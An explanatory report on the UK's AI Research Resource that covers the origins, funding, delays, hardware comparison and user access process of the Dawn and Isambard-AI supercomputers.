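# Dawn and Isambard-AI, the first two supercomputers of the UK AI Research Resource

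## How the AI Research Resource came to have two supercomputers

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a British government programme that gives researchers, companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers built for artificial intelligence. It originally had two machines: Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, with 1,024 AI chips made by Intel, and Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, with 5,448 made by Nvidia. On 15 October 2026, a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, replaced Dawn in the Gateway call, the programme's entry route for new users.

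A supercomputer is a large set of servers joined by a network fast enough for them to work on one problem together. In a supercomputer for AI, most of the arithmetic happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, but this ability also makes them well suited to training AI models, which consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A large model is too much for one GPU, so its developers spread the work over hundreds or thousands of them. These GPUs have to exchange results constantly, so the same number of GPUs in separate offices would be no substitute for a supercomputer.

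### Why the government wanted a public machine

In the summer of 2022 the government commissioned a review of the UK's large-scale computing from a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor who was also a vice-president of research at Google. The *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, published in March 2023, put the country's share of the world's supercomputing capacity at 1.3%. The position was worse for AI. Public researchers had fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100s, the standard high-end AI chip of the time. The Leonardo supercomputer in the EU had 14,000 and Perlmutter in the US had 6,000, though both also served other sciences. Meta had used 21,400 in 2022.

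In its report, the panel illustrated the shortage with a 2020 project in which researchers at Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind used neural networks to solve a central equation of quantum chemistry. The project used 850,000 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one GPU used for one hour) on a German supercomputer. According to the panel, no public machine in the UK could have done the job, the industrial partners could not open their own systems, and commercial cloud services cost too much and lacked fast enough links between chips. The panel also warned that scarce computing would drive talented people abroad, but said it had only anecdotal evidence for this.

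Its sixth recommendation was to establish an AI Research Resource by summer 2023 with at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators (GPUs and similar chips). The panel chose that number partly by comparison with recent academic projects. French researchers had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100s over four months, and a Chinese group had used 768 for a little over two months. With 3,000 chips, the UK could have run three projects as large as the Chinese one at once and had several hundred chips left for small experiments. The resource would still have had far less computing power than the largest companies. The panel cited an estimate from the AI developer Anthropic that the American public sector would need about 100,000 GPUs to compete with private laboratories.

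The Spring Budget that month set aside £100 million for the AIRR. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, tripled this to £300 million on 1 November 2023, the first day of the AI Safety Summit, the UK's international meeting on AI risk at Bletchley Park. The public research funder, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), named Dawn as the second machine in *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, alongside the Isambard-AI project announced in September. UKRI promised that the two would raise the country's AI computing capacity at least thirtyfold. The same round of announcements included plans to link the two sites and to give government safety researchers priority.

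### Two universities and two sets of suppliers

The panel had recommended a number of chips and a date, but not a number of sites. Urgency shaped the choice of sites. *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), which gives the Bristol side's account, reports that the search began at the start of July 2023, when supercomputing centres were asked whether any of them could provide space, power and staff for a large AI machine within 12 months.

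Bristol could host a large machine quickly because its team was already preparing to install Isambard 3, a smaller conventional supercomputer, in a prefabricated data centre in the car park of the National Composites Centre, on the edge of the city. The site had spare room and up to 5 megawatts of power, and planning permission there took eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre. In mid-July the university proposed a machine with 3,000 GPUs, the panel's figure. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which funded the AIRR, first called the team on 18 August and within weeks asked for the largest system the power supply could support. The government announced the award on 13 September. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) won the contract in mid-October and worked with Nvidia to fit 5,448 GPUs within the 5-megawatt limit.

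Before Cambridge had an AIRR machine, it spent two years working with Dell, Intel and others to design Dawn's servers, cooling, network and software, according to a talk by Paul Calleja, the university's director of research computing (Calleja, 2025). Because of that work, Dawn was delivered only eight weeks after the purchase order. In a 2024 interview with Data Center Dynamics, Calleja said he chose Intel over Nvidia because he preferred Intel's open programming tools, which let the same code run on other makers' chips, and because he wanted the country to avoid depending on one supplier. His rule of thumb was to put two-thirds of public hardware money into the market leader and one-third into growing an alternative. Intel had its own motive, since Dawn gave it a prominent place to show that its GPUs could compete.

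The order of events suggests that availability, more than a deliberate hedge against Nvidia, explains the pairing. Each university came with a site and industrial partners it already knew, and the department left the buying to them. In a written answer of June 2026, published as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ministers said that "delivery partners" had procured the hardware and that DSIT held no central record of when they bought the chips. The review does argue for diverse supply chains and for varied AI hardware at regional centres, and the eventual division of the money was close to Calleja's rule. But supplier diversity seems to have been Cambridge's reason, which the government was happy to adopt, more than the government's own plan.

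### What the different totals cover

Bristol received £225 million of the £300 million, according to the University of Bristol's *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* (2023). ITPro's *UK supercomputer boom as HPE and Dell receive funding* reports that the other £75 million was awarded to Dell for Dawn. This seems hard to reconcile with the report in Data Center Dynamics that Intel and Dell offered to pay for the whole first phase of Dawn themselves. Calleja calls the arrangement a "co-investment partnership", so the £75 million was probably the public money on the Cambridge side rather than the price of the machine.

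Official documents give other totals for the programme, which do not all cover the same things. The £300 million announced in 2023 was for the first phase, and the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) still used that figure for the two machines together in June 2025. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* (2026) gives a higher figure for Isambard-AI and Dawn, "over c.£350million by 2030". Running costs are the most likely explanation for the difference. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues put the cost of the Bristol hardware, data centre and plant at over £200 million, or over £300 million with five or six years of electricity and staff. On those numbers, Isambard-AI alone would use up the original £300 million over its life.

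The lower figure is harder to explain. It comes from Stotles' *PS24280*, a tender-site copy of the notice awarding the consultancy London Economics a contract to evaluate the AIRR. The notice describes the AIRR as "a £250m project". This figure may leave out some operating costs, but this is a guess. It is certainly not the "up to £250 million" in UKRI's list of AI investments, which is separate money for cloud computing that the government announced in July 2025.

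### Promised dates and actual dates

UKRI said in November 2023 that Dawn would be fully operational by the end of the year. The hardware was ready on time. On 2 November, Intel (2023) quoted Calleja as saying the machine was "deployed and ready to use now", and that month it entered the TOP500 world ranking of supercomputers in about 40th place.

Opening Dawn to users took much longer. Early scientific work began at the start of 2024, according to Calleja, and the official launch followed in February. But in a written answer of April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the minister Kanishka Narayan said that Dawn was "not yet publicly operational" in July 2024, and that only around 400 of its chips were available, to early users and for commissioning. A UK-wide call for early access opened in January 2025, as the University of Cambridge's *Minister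 for AI and Digital Government visits Cambridge* (2025) records, and by March Dawn had 140 users on 65 projects. Narayan said the AIRR became an operational service in July 2025, which means that people outside the early-access group got access about a year and a half later than promised in 2023.

Bristol had promised a first phase in March 2024 and the full machine that summer. The first phase consisted of 168 Grace Hopper superchips, Nvidia modules that each join a processor to a GPU and count as one GPU in AIRR figures. It was housed in Isambard 3's data centre because its own did not yet exist. Lorries brought the data centre in parts on 11 March, a crew assembled it in 24 hours, and the team powered up the computer on 26 March, nearly on schedule. *Phase one of Isambard-AI launches into Top500 and Green500*, from GW4, the alliance of four western universities behind the earlier Isambard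 machines, reports that the computer was officially live when it entered the rankings that May. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* dates the first pilot work by early users to towards the end of 2024.

The remaining 5,280 superchips arrived about a year late. By April 2024 the Bristol team had moved its forecast for full production from the summer to the end of the year. According to NVIDIA, builders broke ground on the main site only in June 2024, the summer the finished machine was supposed to open. Installation followed in early 2025, and the full system was running by June. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, launched it in July, and ordinary users began using it in August. The project took 21 months from contract to launch, instead of the planned 12.

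Isambard-AI was still built quickly. The university says in insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* that such a project usually takes four to five years. The project missed its original date because that date assumed a team could start with a car park and design, house and commission one of the world's largest AI machines in under a year.

### The second phase of Dawn

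The machine of November 2023 was officially "Dawn Phase 1", and in the same Intel statement Calleja said that a second phase, "if taken forward", would follow in 2024 with ten times the performance. Later coverage tended to omit his condition. ITPro reported that the second phase was expected in 2024. A few months later, Data Center Dynamics reported that it would arrive that year and that the government had promised £500 million for it.

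That sum almost certainly covered more than Dawn. In the Autumn Statement of November 2023, the UK government had promised £500 million over two years to expand the whole AIRR. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of technology spending, which included that £500 million and £800 million for a much larger general-purpose supercomputer in Edinburgh. DSIT told BBC News, in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, that the previous government had promised the money without ever allocating it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that the department had been heading for an underspend. Both claims can be true, because an underspend in one year does not fund a building programme that lasts several years.

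The cuts did not affect the first £300 million. DSIT said that this money was already in place and distributed, and that work would continue as planned, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. Dawn therefore kept its funding, and the loss of the £500 million cannot explain Isambard-AI's delay.

Dawn's planned tenfold second phase was never built. Calleja's slides of March 2025 list two phases for Isambard-AI and one for Dawn, and in April 2026 Narayan gave Dawn's size as the same 1,024 chips. No minister seems to have specifically announced the second phase's cancellation, but the fund that would most plausibly have paid for it disappeared, and the 2024 date passed. In January 2026 ministers announced £36 million for an expansion at Cambridge, which took the form of Zenith, a separate machine with AMD chips.

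### How the balance between the machines changed

Because the two machines arrived at different times, their relative size reversed.

| Date | Dawn | Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 1,024 GPUs installed | none |
| July 2024 | 1,024 installed, about 400 in early use | 168 |
| July 2025 | 1,024 | 5,448 |
| April 2026 | 1,024 | 5,448 |

For about a year and a half, Dawn was the larger AIRR machine. Even with 400 chips in use, it had more than twice as many as Bristol's first phase, and the full machine was about two and a half times as fast on the TOP500 benchmark. During that period the programme had fewer than a fifth of the GPUs it would eventually have, and most were made by Intel, whose GPUs were less familiar to AI researchers. The programme did not meet the panel's target of 3,000 accelerators, which the panel had wanted by summer 2023, until Bristol's second phase began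 operating in 2025.

The AIRR then reached more than twice its target within weeks, and Dawn's share of its GPUs fell to about 16%. If the second phase had gone ahead, Cambridge might have had a machine similar in scale to Bristol's. Instead, the AIRR opened as a national service with one very large Nvidia system and a much smaller Intel one.

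## How the two machines differ in hardware and scale

Isambard-AI has 5.3 times as many GPUs as Dawn and four times as much GPU memory, but it is about 11 times as fast on the test that ranks the world's supercomputers. These ratios differ partly because the machines use different chips and partly because they reached different fractions of their theoretical speed in the ranking test.

### Chips and servers

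Dawn consists of 256 Dell servers, called nodes. According to the University of Cambridge's user documentation, *Dawn*, each node has two Intel Xeon processors with 96 cores in total, about a terabyte of ordinary memory and four Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550s. Each GPU has its own 128 GB of much faster memory. Aurora, a far larger supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, uses the same GPU. Slides from the University of Cambridge describe Dawn as the fastest Intel GPU system in Europe and the second fastest in the world.

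Isambard-AI's nodes also have four GPUs each, but every GPU has its own processor. According to *System Specifications* from the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine, Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes, each with four Grace Hopper superchips (GH200s). Each superchip contains a 72-core Grace processor with 120 GB of memory and an H100 GPU with 96 GB.

In Dawn, data travels between the Xeons and the GPUs over PCI Express, the standard connection for add-in hardware. Isambard-AI's GH200 joins the processor and GPU with a dedicated link that carries up to 900 GB per second, about seven times as much as PCI Express according to NVIDIA. The GPU can read the processor's memory directly over this link, which helps when a model or dataset is too big for the GPU's own memory.

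Each of Dawn's GPUs has a third more memory than each of Isambard-AI's, so it can hold a larger model. A language model with 55 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 110 GB. It fits on one of Dawn's GPUs, but on Isambard-AI part of it would have to go in the CPU's memory or on a second GPU. The memory on Isambard-AI's Nvidia GPUs is somewhat faster, at up to 4 TB per second. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood gives about 3.3 TB per second for Dawn's Intel GPUs.

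### Network and storage

The two machines' networks have very similar specifications. Both give every GPU its own connection of 200 gigabits per second, or 800 per node. Isambard-AI uses HPE's Slingshot network. Dawn uses InfiniBand, which Nvidia makes, so Cambridge relies on Nvidia for an essential part of the machine even though its GPUs are Intel's.

According to Calleja, Dawn's network has 34 km of cable and enough capacity for all 1,024 GPUs to send data at full speed at once. A job that needs a few hundred GPUs should therefore have about as much network capacity per GPU at either site, but one that needs 2,000 can only run on Isambard-AI in Bristol.

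Isambard-AI has nearly 25 petabytes of storage, all of it flash. About 20 petabytes form the main file system. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected this system to read data at up to 2,500 GB per second. Most of the rest is a separate system that can keep different groups' sensitive data apart. Dawn has 5 petabytes of spinning disk and 3 of flash, and Calleja says the flash runs at over 3,000 GB per second. If both figures are right, Dawn's flash is faster than Isambard-AI's main file system while serving less than a fifth as many GPUs. The comparison is rough because the Isambard-AI figure is a forecast from before installation.

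### Cooling and power

Both machines are liquid-cooled. Intel requires liquid cooling for the 600-watt version of its GPU, and Dawn's nodes were Dell's first generation of water-cooled GPU servers. Cambridge fitted 2 megawatts of liquid cooling into its existing data centre. Dawn draws about 1 megawatt.

Bristol had more power but very little room, so the computer, transformers, chillers and pumps had to fit into about 550 square metres of car park. HPE's cabinets hold 440 GPUs each, so the second phase's 5,280 superchips fit in 12 cabinets. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues compare this with an Nvidia design that holds 32 per cabinet. The cooling system works with water as warm as 32°C, and in Bristol's mild climate the team expected to need its chillers only about 2% of the time.

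BriCS also caps each superchip at 660 watts, although Nvidia allows up to 1,000. The 5,448 superchips therefore draw at most 3.6 megawatts in total, which leaves room for the network, storage and cooling within the site's 5-megawatt limit.

Data centres measure their overheads by power usage effectiveness, the total power they draw divided by the power that reaches the computers. Data Center Dynamics reports 1.14 for the whole Cambridge data centre. Bristol's target was under 1.1.

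Isambard-AI's reputation as one of the world's greenest supercomputers comes from its small first phase, which has 168 superchips. In a run tuned for efficiency, this phase reached 5.67 petaFLOP/s (5.67 × 10^15 arithmetic operations per second) on 82 kilowatts, according to TOP500. That is 68.8 gigaFLOP/s per watt, which put it second in the Green500 efficiency ranking, as Data Center Dynamics' *UK's fastest supercomputer Isambard-AI comes online* reports.

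When the full machine launched in July 2025, the university described Isambard-AI on insideHPC as the fourth greenest supercomputer in the world. But the full machine's entry in the June 2025 list has no power figure, so that rank almost certainly belongs to the first phase too. If the full machine draws at most 5 megawatts, its efficiency is at least 43 gigaFLOP/s per watt. The same rough calculation gives about 19 for Dawn.

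### Number precision and the 21 exaFLOP/s headline

McIntosh-Smith and colleagues report that Isambard-AI can perform over 21 exaFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic and over 250 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. An exaFLOP/s is 1,000 petaFLOP/s, so the same chips are about 84 times as fast at the lower precision.

A computer stores a number with a fractional part in a fixed number of bits, using some for its scale and others for its digits. A 64-bit number keeps about 16 significant digits, which many physical simulations need because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers. BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, has 8 bits for scale and 7 for digits, so it keeps only two or three significant digits.

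Chips work faster with shorter numbers. Halving the length lets a chip fetch twice as many numbers from memory in the same time and usually do about twice as many operations at once. AI chips also have special circuits for multiplying tables of short numbers, which increase this speed advantage. For one GH200, NVIDIA gives a peak of 67 teraFLOP/s (trillions of operations per second) at 64 bits, 990 at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits.

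Isambard-AI's headline figure of 21 exaFLOP/s includes a further doubling from sparsity. Divided among 5,448 GPUs, it comes to about 3,850 teraFLOP/s each, close to the 3,958 that NVIDIA quotes for 8-bit arithmetic "with sparsity". This speed applies only when half the numbers in a table are zeros, in a regular pattern that lets the chip skip them, which is not the case in ordinary training. Without sparsity, Isambard-AI's theoretical 8-bit peak is about 10.8 exaFLOP/s, which real programs do not reach.

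Dawn has no equivalent figure because its GPUs do not support 8-bit floating-point arithmetic in hardware. Intel's technical overview lists two 16-bit formats, a shortened 32-bit format and 8-bit integers for the GPU's AI circuits. The integers have no bits for scale, and Intel describes them as useful for running a finished model but not for training one. The lowest precision at which Dawn's hardware can speed up training is therefore 16 bits. Lockwood adds that the chip has no sparsity feature.

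The university's launch announcement nevertheless gave a joint total of "23 AI ExaFLOPs" for the two machines. This total probably includes Dawn's speed on 8-bit integers. An Intel presentation gives 1,678 trillion integer operations per second for each of Dawn's GPUs, or 1.7 quintillion in all, and adding this to Isambard-AI's 21 quintillion makes about 23 quintillion. If so, the total mixes integer and floating-point operations and counts sparsity for only one of the machines.

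### How many times larger is Isambard-AI?

The table gives each machine's figures and the ratio between them. The 16-bit and 8-bit speeds are the manufacturers' peak speeds per GPU, without sparsity, multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Measure | Dawn | Isambard-AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | 5.3 |
| Nodes | 256 | 1,362 | 5.3 |
| Processors | 512 Intel Xeon | 5,448 Nvidia Grace (Arm) | 10.6 |
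| Total GPU memory | 131 TB | 523 TB | 4.0 |
| Network per node | 800 Gb/s | 800 Gb/s | 1.0 |
| Storage | 8 PB, part disk | nearly 25 PB, all flash | about 3 |
| Power | about 1 MW | under 5 MW | under 5 |
| Linpack score (64-bit) | 19.46 petaFLOP/s | 216.50 petaFLOP/s | 11.1 |
| Theoretical peak (64-bit) | 53.85 petaFLOP/s | 278.58 petaFLOP/s | 5.2 |
| 16-bit peak | 0.86 exaFLOP/s | 5.4 exaFLOP/s | 6.3 |
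| 8-bit peak | 1.7 exaop/s, integers only | 10.8 exaFLOP/s | 6.3 |

The 16-bit ratio of 6.3 is probably the fairest summary for training AI models, since both machines support the format and developers commonly train with it. It is larger than the ratio of GPU numbers because each Nvidia GPU's 16-bit peak is 18% higher than each Intel GPU's. The memory ratio of 4.0 matters more for work limited by model size.

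The Linpack ratio of 11.1 is the outlier. Linpack, the test used to rank the TOP500 list, times a machine as it solves a large set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, about 3.9 million equations for Dawn and 10.4 million for Isambard-AI. Dawn reached 19.46 petaFLOP/s, or 19.0 teraFLOP/s per GPU, according to TOP500's *Dawn*.

Isambard-AI achieved the 216.50 petaFLOP/s in its TOP500 entry using only part of the machine. Lockwood notes that the run took 58 minutes on 1,260 nodes, which contain 5,040 GPUs, so each GPU averaged 43.0 teraFLOP/s. Isambard-AI therefore used 4.9 times as many GPUs as Dawn and got 2.3 times as much performance from each, which accounts for the 11-fold difference between their results. At the same speed per GPU, the full machine would reach about 234 petaFLOP/s, still short of the 250 that McIntosh-Smith and colleagues forecast in 2024.

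The chips have similar theoretical speeds, which explain very little of the difference in performance per GPU. Isambard-AI reached 78% of its theoretical peak, while Dawn reached only 36%, probably in part because of haste. Calleja says that Dawn went from delivery to its TOP500 result in three weeks, and that it was the first cluster to join Intel GPUs with InfiniBand. The June 2025 list still used Dawn's score from November 2023, so it does not reflect any later software improvements.

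The theoretical peak is also hard for Intel's chip to reach, because it assumes that every GPU runs at its top clock speed of 1.6 GHz, well above the base speed of 0.9 GHz. At the base speed, the peak would be about 29 teraFLOP/s per GPU, and Dawn's 19 would be nearly two-thirds of that. If power or heat kept the GPUs well below their top speed during the test, this would explain much of the shortfall.

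Isambard-AI lost very little speed per GPU as it grew. The 168 GPUs of its first phase averaged 44.2 teraFLOP/s each on the same test, and the average fell by only about 3% when the machine ran on 30 times as many. This is good evidence that the network can handle very large jobs, at least for Linpack, though training a model makes different demands on a network.

### Places in the world ranking

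Dawn was 40th on the TOP500 list when it launched in November 2023. Isambard-AI's first phase entered at 128th in June 2024, when Dawn was 51st. The full Isambard-AI took 11th place in June 2025, a month before its official launch, and held it that November, when Dawn was 92nd. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that Isambard-AI had fallen to 15th and Dawn to 117th by November 2026.

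Dawn fell from 40th place because other countries and companies installed faster machines, and it could not keep up without its second phase. The list is also a weak guide to usefulness for AI, because it ranks machines by their speed at 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses.

### Software for Dawn's Intel GPUs

Each machine has one component that much existing AI software does not expect: the GPU in Dawn and the processor in Isambard-AI.

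Most AI researchers are used to Nvidia GPUs, which they program through CUDA, Nvidia's own set of tools. CUDA programs do not run directly on Intel's GPUs. Intel's alternative is oneAPI, the open set of tools that Calleja preferred, which uses SYCL, an extension of C++. Many researchers never write in CUDA or SYCL and instead use PyTorch, a library of ready-made parts for neural networks, which runs its calculations through CUDA or Intel's software.

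In March 2025 Calleja said his team was surprised by how easily PyTorch programs written for Nvidia GPUs ran on Dawn, and that their performance without tuning was "acceptable". Cambridge had reason to be optimistic, since it chose the hardware. Aurora's users work with the same GPU, so their experience is a useful check on his account.

The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF), which runs Aurora, broadly agrees with Calleja. ALCF's *AI Frameworks on Aurora and Sunspot* (2024) describes the frameworks users already use as "well supported", despite the lack of CUDA. But ALCF tells users to load an Intel extension alongside PyTorch, and warns that each GPU appears as two devices by default because it consists of two linked halves. With that setting, a program on one of Dawn's nodes would find eight devices instead of four.

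Larger projects run into more trouble. *Porting a Climate Emulator to Aurora*, by rajeeja, a developer who moved weather-forecasting models to Aurora, lists several ways such programs fail. Some call CUDA functions directly. Others do not recognise the settings the supercomputer uses to start a job on many nodes. Combinations of number formats that work on one maker's software can also be unsafe on another's, and a quick test might miss this problem.

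Calleja's claim therefore seems right for fairly standard PyTorch programs but too optimistic for complicated ones. "Acceptable" is also hard to judge without numbers. In 2024 Data Center Dynamics noted that Intel had not published low-precision results for Dawn, and neither university seems to have timed the same training job on both machines, so the ratio of their 16-bit speeds in practice could be quite different from 6.3.

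Programs written directly in CUDA are harder to move. Codeplay's *Hosting the DiRAC Hackathon* (2024) describes a three-day event for British physics and astronomy groups, where each team got a Dawn node and help from specialists. Codeplay, which Intel owns, reports significant progress, but the main aims were only to convert the code to SYCL and get some basic work running on the GPUs.

The UK Atomic Energy Authority had a more complete success using Dawn to speed up OpenMC, a program that simulates how neutrons travel through a reactor. In its summary for the ISC supercomputing conference, the Authority said this was possible only because OpenMC is open source and because Dawn resembles Aurora, where Argonne had already done related work. A British group using software that Argonne had not worked on would have had to do more of the work itself.

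Once a team has converted its code to SYCL, it can use both machines. *Performance Portability of Out-of-Kernel Optimizations on GPUs* (2026) reports SYCL versions of a drug-discovery program for the GH200, the Max 1550 and an AMD GPU, although the researchers also had to build the compiler from source. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues ran a memory test written in SYCL, CUDA and several other languages on Isambard-AI, and the results came close to the hardware's limit. This supports Calleja's case for open tools, but Isambard-AI can run both CUDA and SYCL programs, while Dawn can run only SYCL programs, which are less common.

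### Software for Isambard-AI's Arm processors

Isambard-AI uses a common type of GPU, but its Grace processors use the Arm instruction set, which defines the basic commands a processor can execute. Most servers, including Dawn's, use x86, and a program compiled for x86 will not run on Arm. BriCS's *How Isambard works* warns that software environments created on x86 machines and many ready-made packages from the internet will therefore not work on Isambard-AI. It recommends compiling code on Isambard-AI itself.

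The Bristol team had the same problem when it set up the first phase. The planned login nodes had x86 processors, so software prepared there would not have matched the rest of the machine. The team used two of the 42 Arm nodes as login nodes instead, which took eight of the 168 GPUs away from research. The second phase has separate Arm login nodes without GPUs.

Rebuilding software for Arm is usually easier than converting CUDA code because the program itself often needs no changes, but it depends on every component having a good Arm version. *Serving LLMs in HPC Clusters* (2025), a comparison of chips for running language models, reported compatibility problems between Arm and vLLM, a popular program for this task, on a GH200. The test used a single GH200 in the US and software from mid-2025, so the result may no longer hold. A research group that uses a less popular package may have to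 fix such problems itself.

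## How users apply for and reach the two machines

Researchers apply for time on Dawn or Isambard-AI through one website and can log in to either with their university account. The machines are otherwise barely connected, although the government suggested a closer connection when it announced Dawn in November 2023.

In the UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* (2023), ministers promised to "build and connect" the two supercomputers. UKRI said that software called Scientific OpenStack would join them through a "cloud-based service layer", so that researchers could use both at the same time.

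OpenStack is free software that cloud operators use to divide a large set of servers among many users, each of whom gets what looks like a private system. Cambridge developed the scientific version with StackHPC, a small Bristol company. Researchers can use it to set up clusters of servers on demand, according to the Cambridge Open Zettascale Lab's *Scientific OpenStack*.

Cambridge adopted Scientific OpenStack, and Calleja says it controls all of the university's research computing, including Dawn. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues describe Bristol's Isambard-AI as running on Cray Systems Management, HPE's own cloud-style software. Scientific OpenStack therefore seems never to have become a shared layer across both machines. Instead, a lighter system for managing users and their allocations links the sites.

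### AIRRFED and the AIRRPortal

The two universities built this system in a one-year demonstrator project called AIRRFED (AI Research Resource Federation), which began in March 2024. According to Calleja, the small team reused existing European software because it wanted a working product quickly.

MyAccessID, a service from the European research network GÉANT, identifies users. Researchers pick their university from a list and log in on its login page, and MyAccessID then passes on their name, institution and email address. Waldur, a program from the Estonian company OpenNode, determines what each user may do. It records projects, their members and their allocations.

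Each site has its own Waldur portal, and the national AIRRPortal is linked to both. *Status of UK AI Supercomputing* (Alam, 2025) describes how they work together. When UKRI or the department awards time to a project, the AIRRPortal sends an instruction to the chosen site, which creates the project and gives its users access. The site then reports their usage back, so officials can follow it on one screen instead of waiting for quarterly reports.

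Sadaf Alam, who helped design Isambard-AI, calls this "a thin federation" because each site keeps control of its own service. The team demonstrated the AIRRPortal in March 2025 and launched it that July. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) reports that UKRI and DSIT opened five calls for applications in about six months. The aim was to get researchers from an idea to a running project in days or weeks, because a traditional annual call can take so long that AI research is out of date before it starts.

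### Whether a job can use both machines

Jobs and shared data sets do not seem able to span the two sites. UKRI's calls offered time on "either" machine, and the University of Cambridge says that each approved project goes to one of them, depending on suitability and availability. In February 2026 Alam listed calls, accounting, compliance checks and login as the parts of the federation already in operation. A joint helpdesk was still under development, and the list of planned work did not include a common job queue or file system.

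A job split between Bristol and Cambridge would spend most of its time waiting for data. Slides from a cybersecurity workshop, published by STFC (2024), the UKRI council that runs large scientific facilities, show the Isambard site's connection to Janet, the UK's academic network. The site had two links of 10 gigabits per second each, with a planned upgrade to two of 100. Even after the upgrade, the whole site would have only as much outside capacity as a single GPU has inside either machine. The two halves of the job would also need separately built software.

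A research group could still work at both sites by winning two awards and copying its data between them. The Gateway route doesn't limit how many applications a researcher can make, provided each one is self-contained. Holding two awards is probably the closest users have come to the concurrent access that UKRI promised.

DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE* describes a £487,300 project to connect both machines to trusted research environments, which are secure systems where researchers analyse confidential data without taking it away. The project will test these connections with heart, breast cancer and brain images. It does not connect the two supercomputers to each other.

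"One national resource" therefore accurately describes how people apply, log in and account for their time, although Dawn and Isambard-AI are separate computers.

### From application to award

To apply through the Gateway route, for example, which is for new users and small tests, an applicant logs in to the AIRRPortal and selects the call. Login is through MyAccessID, or by emailed code if the applicant's organisation is not a member. According to UKRI's *AIRR Portal* guidance, the applicant then enters a title, a summary of up to 1,000 characters for publication, and the project's length in days. The applicant also uploads one document with details of the organisation and another with answers to the assessment questions, and picks a machine from a drop-down list. The options were originally Isambard-AI and Dawn, and are now Isambard-AI and Zenith.

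A member of the joint UKRI and government team then gives the application a "light touch review" (UKRI, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*). The team's government members come from the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), which has taken over DSIT's role. The reviewer considers whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and whether it supports government priorities.

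The team sorts applications into three tiers and awards computing time every two weeks. How much it can award depends on how busy the machines are and how many Gateway projects are already running. The top tier comes first, with priority for people who have not used the AIRR before. If there is not enough computing time for everyone in that tier, the team uses "partial randomisation", drawing lots among applications that have already passed review. Any time left may go to the middle tier, again partly by lot. Unsuccessful applicants have to reapply to be considered again.

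Drawing lots suits such a brief review because one official can separate strong proposals from weak ones fairly quickly, but would struggle to justify ranking one strong proposal just above another. However, a good project may miss out by chance, and UKRI's target of access within a month applies only to successful applications.

Successful applicants receive an offer letter, complete an equality monitoring form and get a link to their project. They accept the terms by logging in. They then have three months to use their hours, and can request a single top-up of 50% once they have used more than 90% of the original award.

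### Subsidy rules for companies

Time on the machines is free, but for a company it counts as a public subsidy under the Subsidy Control Act 2022. UKRI therefore limits how much of a project's total cost the award can cover for companies, but not for universities.

| Size of organisation | Feasibility studies and industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
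| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 25% |

Suppose an award is worth £14,000. A small company doing industrial research would need a project with total costs of at least £20,000, so it would have to spend £6,000 of its own money on items such as staff and software. A large company doing experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, would need total costs of £56,000 and would have to cover £42,000 itself.

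### Logging in and paying for time

The award gives users access to one site, through that site's own systems. ExCALIBUR (2024) describes two ways to log in at Bristol. Users who prefer a command line run a small program called Clifton, confirm their identity in a web browser and receive a pass that lasts 12 hours. Others open a web page, choose a project and a number of GPUs, and start a Jupyter notebook, a document in which they can write and run code piece by piece. Calleja describes similar options for AIRRFED sites, including notebooks, remote desktops and command-line access.

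UKRI awards time in GPU hours, but the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) keeps its accounts in node hours. Each node has four GPUs, so 10,000 GPU hours become 2,500 node hours. BriCS charges every job for at least one GPU, even if the job needs only CPUs, and charges for everything the system reserves for a job, even if the job doesn't use it all. When a project runs out of hours, its running jobs can finish but new ones cannot start. The project loses any hours left when it ends.

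Bristol reserves a small part of Isambard-AI for interactive work, where a user tries something and sees the result at once. According to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Job scheduling*, this reservation allows up to 16 GPUs for eight hours, and each GPU hour uses 1.5 GPU hours of a project's allocation. A Gateway project that ran all its work there would get about 6,700 GPU hours instead of 10,000. Ordinary jobs can run for up to 24 hours, so anyone training a model for longer has to save its state and restart.

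### Routes and sizes

Before the AIRRPortal existed, researchers used an expression-of-interest form for early access. In June 2025 the UK government also ran a one-week pilot call for Isambard-AI through a separate online form. The main calls since then have all used the portal.

| Route | GPU hours per project | Project length | Machine | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | up to 10,000 | 3 months | Isambard-AI or Dawn, later Zenith | open by September 2025, no closing date |
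| Rapid Access | up to 20,000 | 3 months | Isambard-AI or Dawn, later Zenith | open by September 2025, no closing date |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Isambard-AI or Dawn | closed 16 January 2026 |
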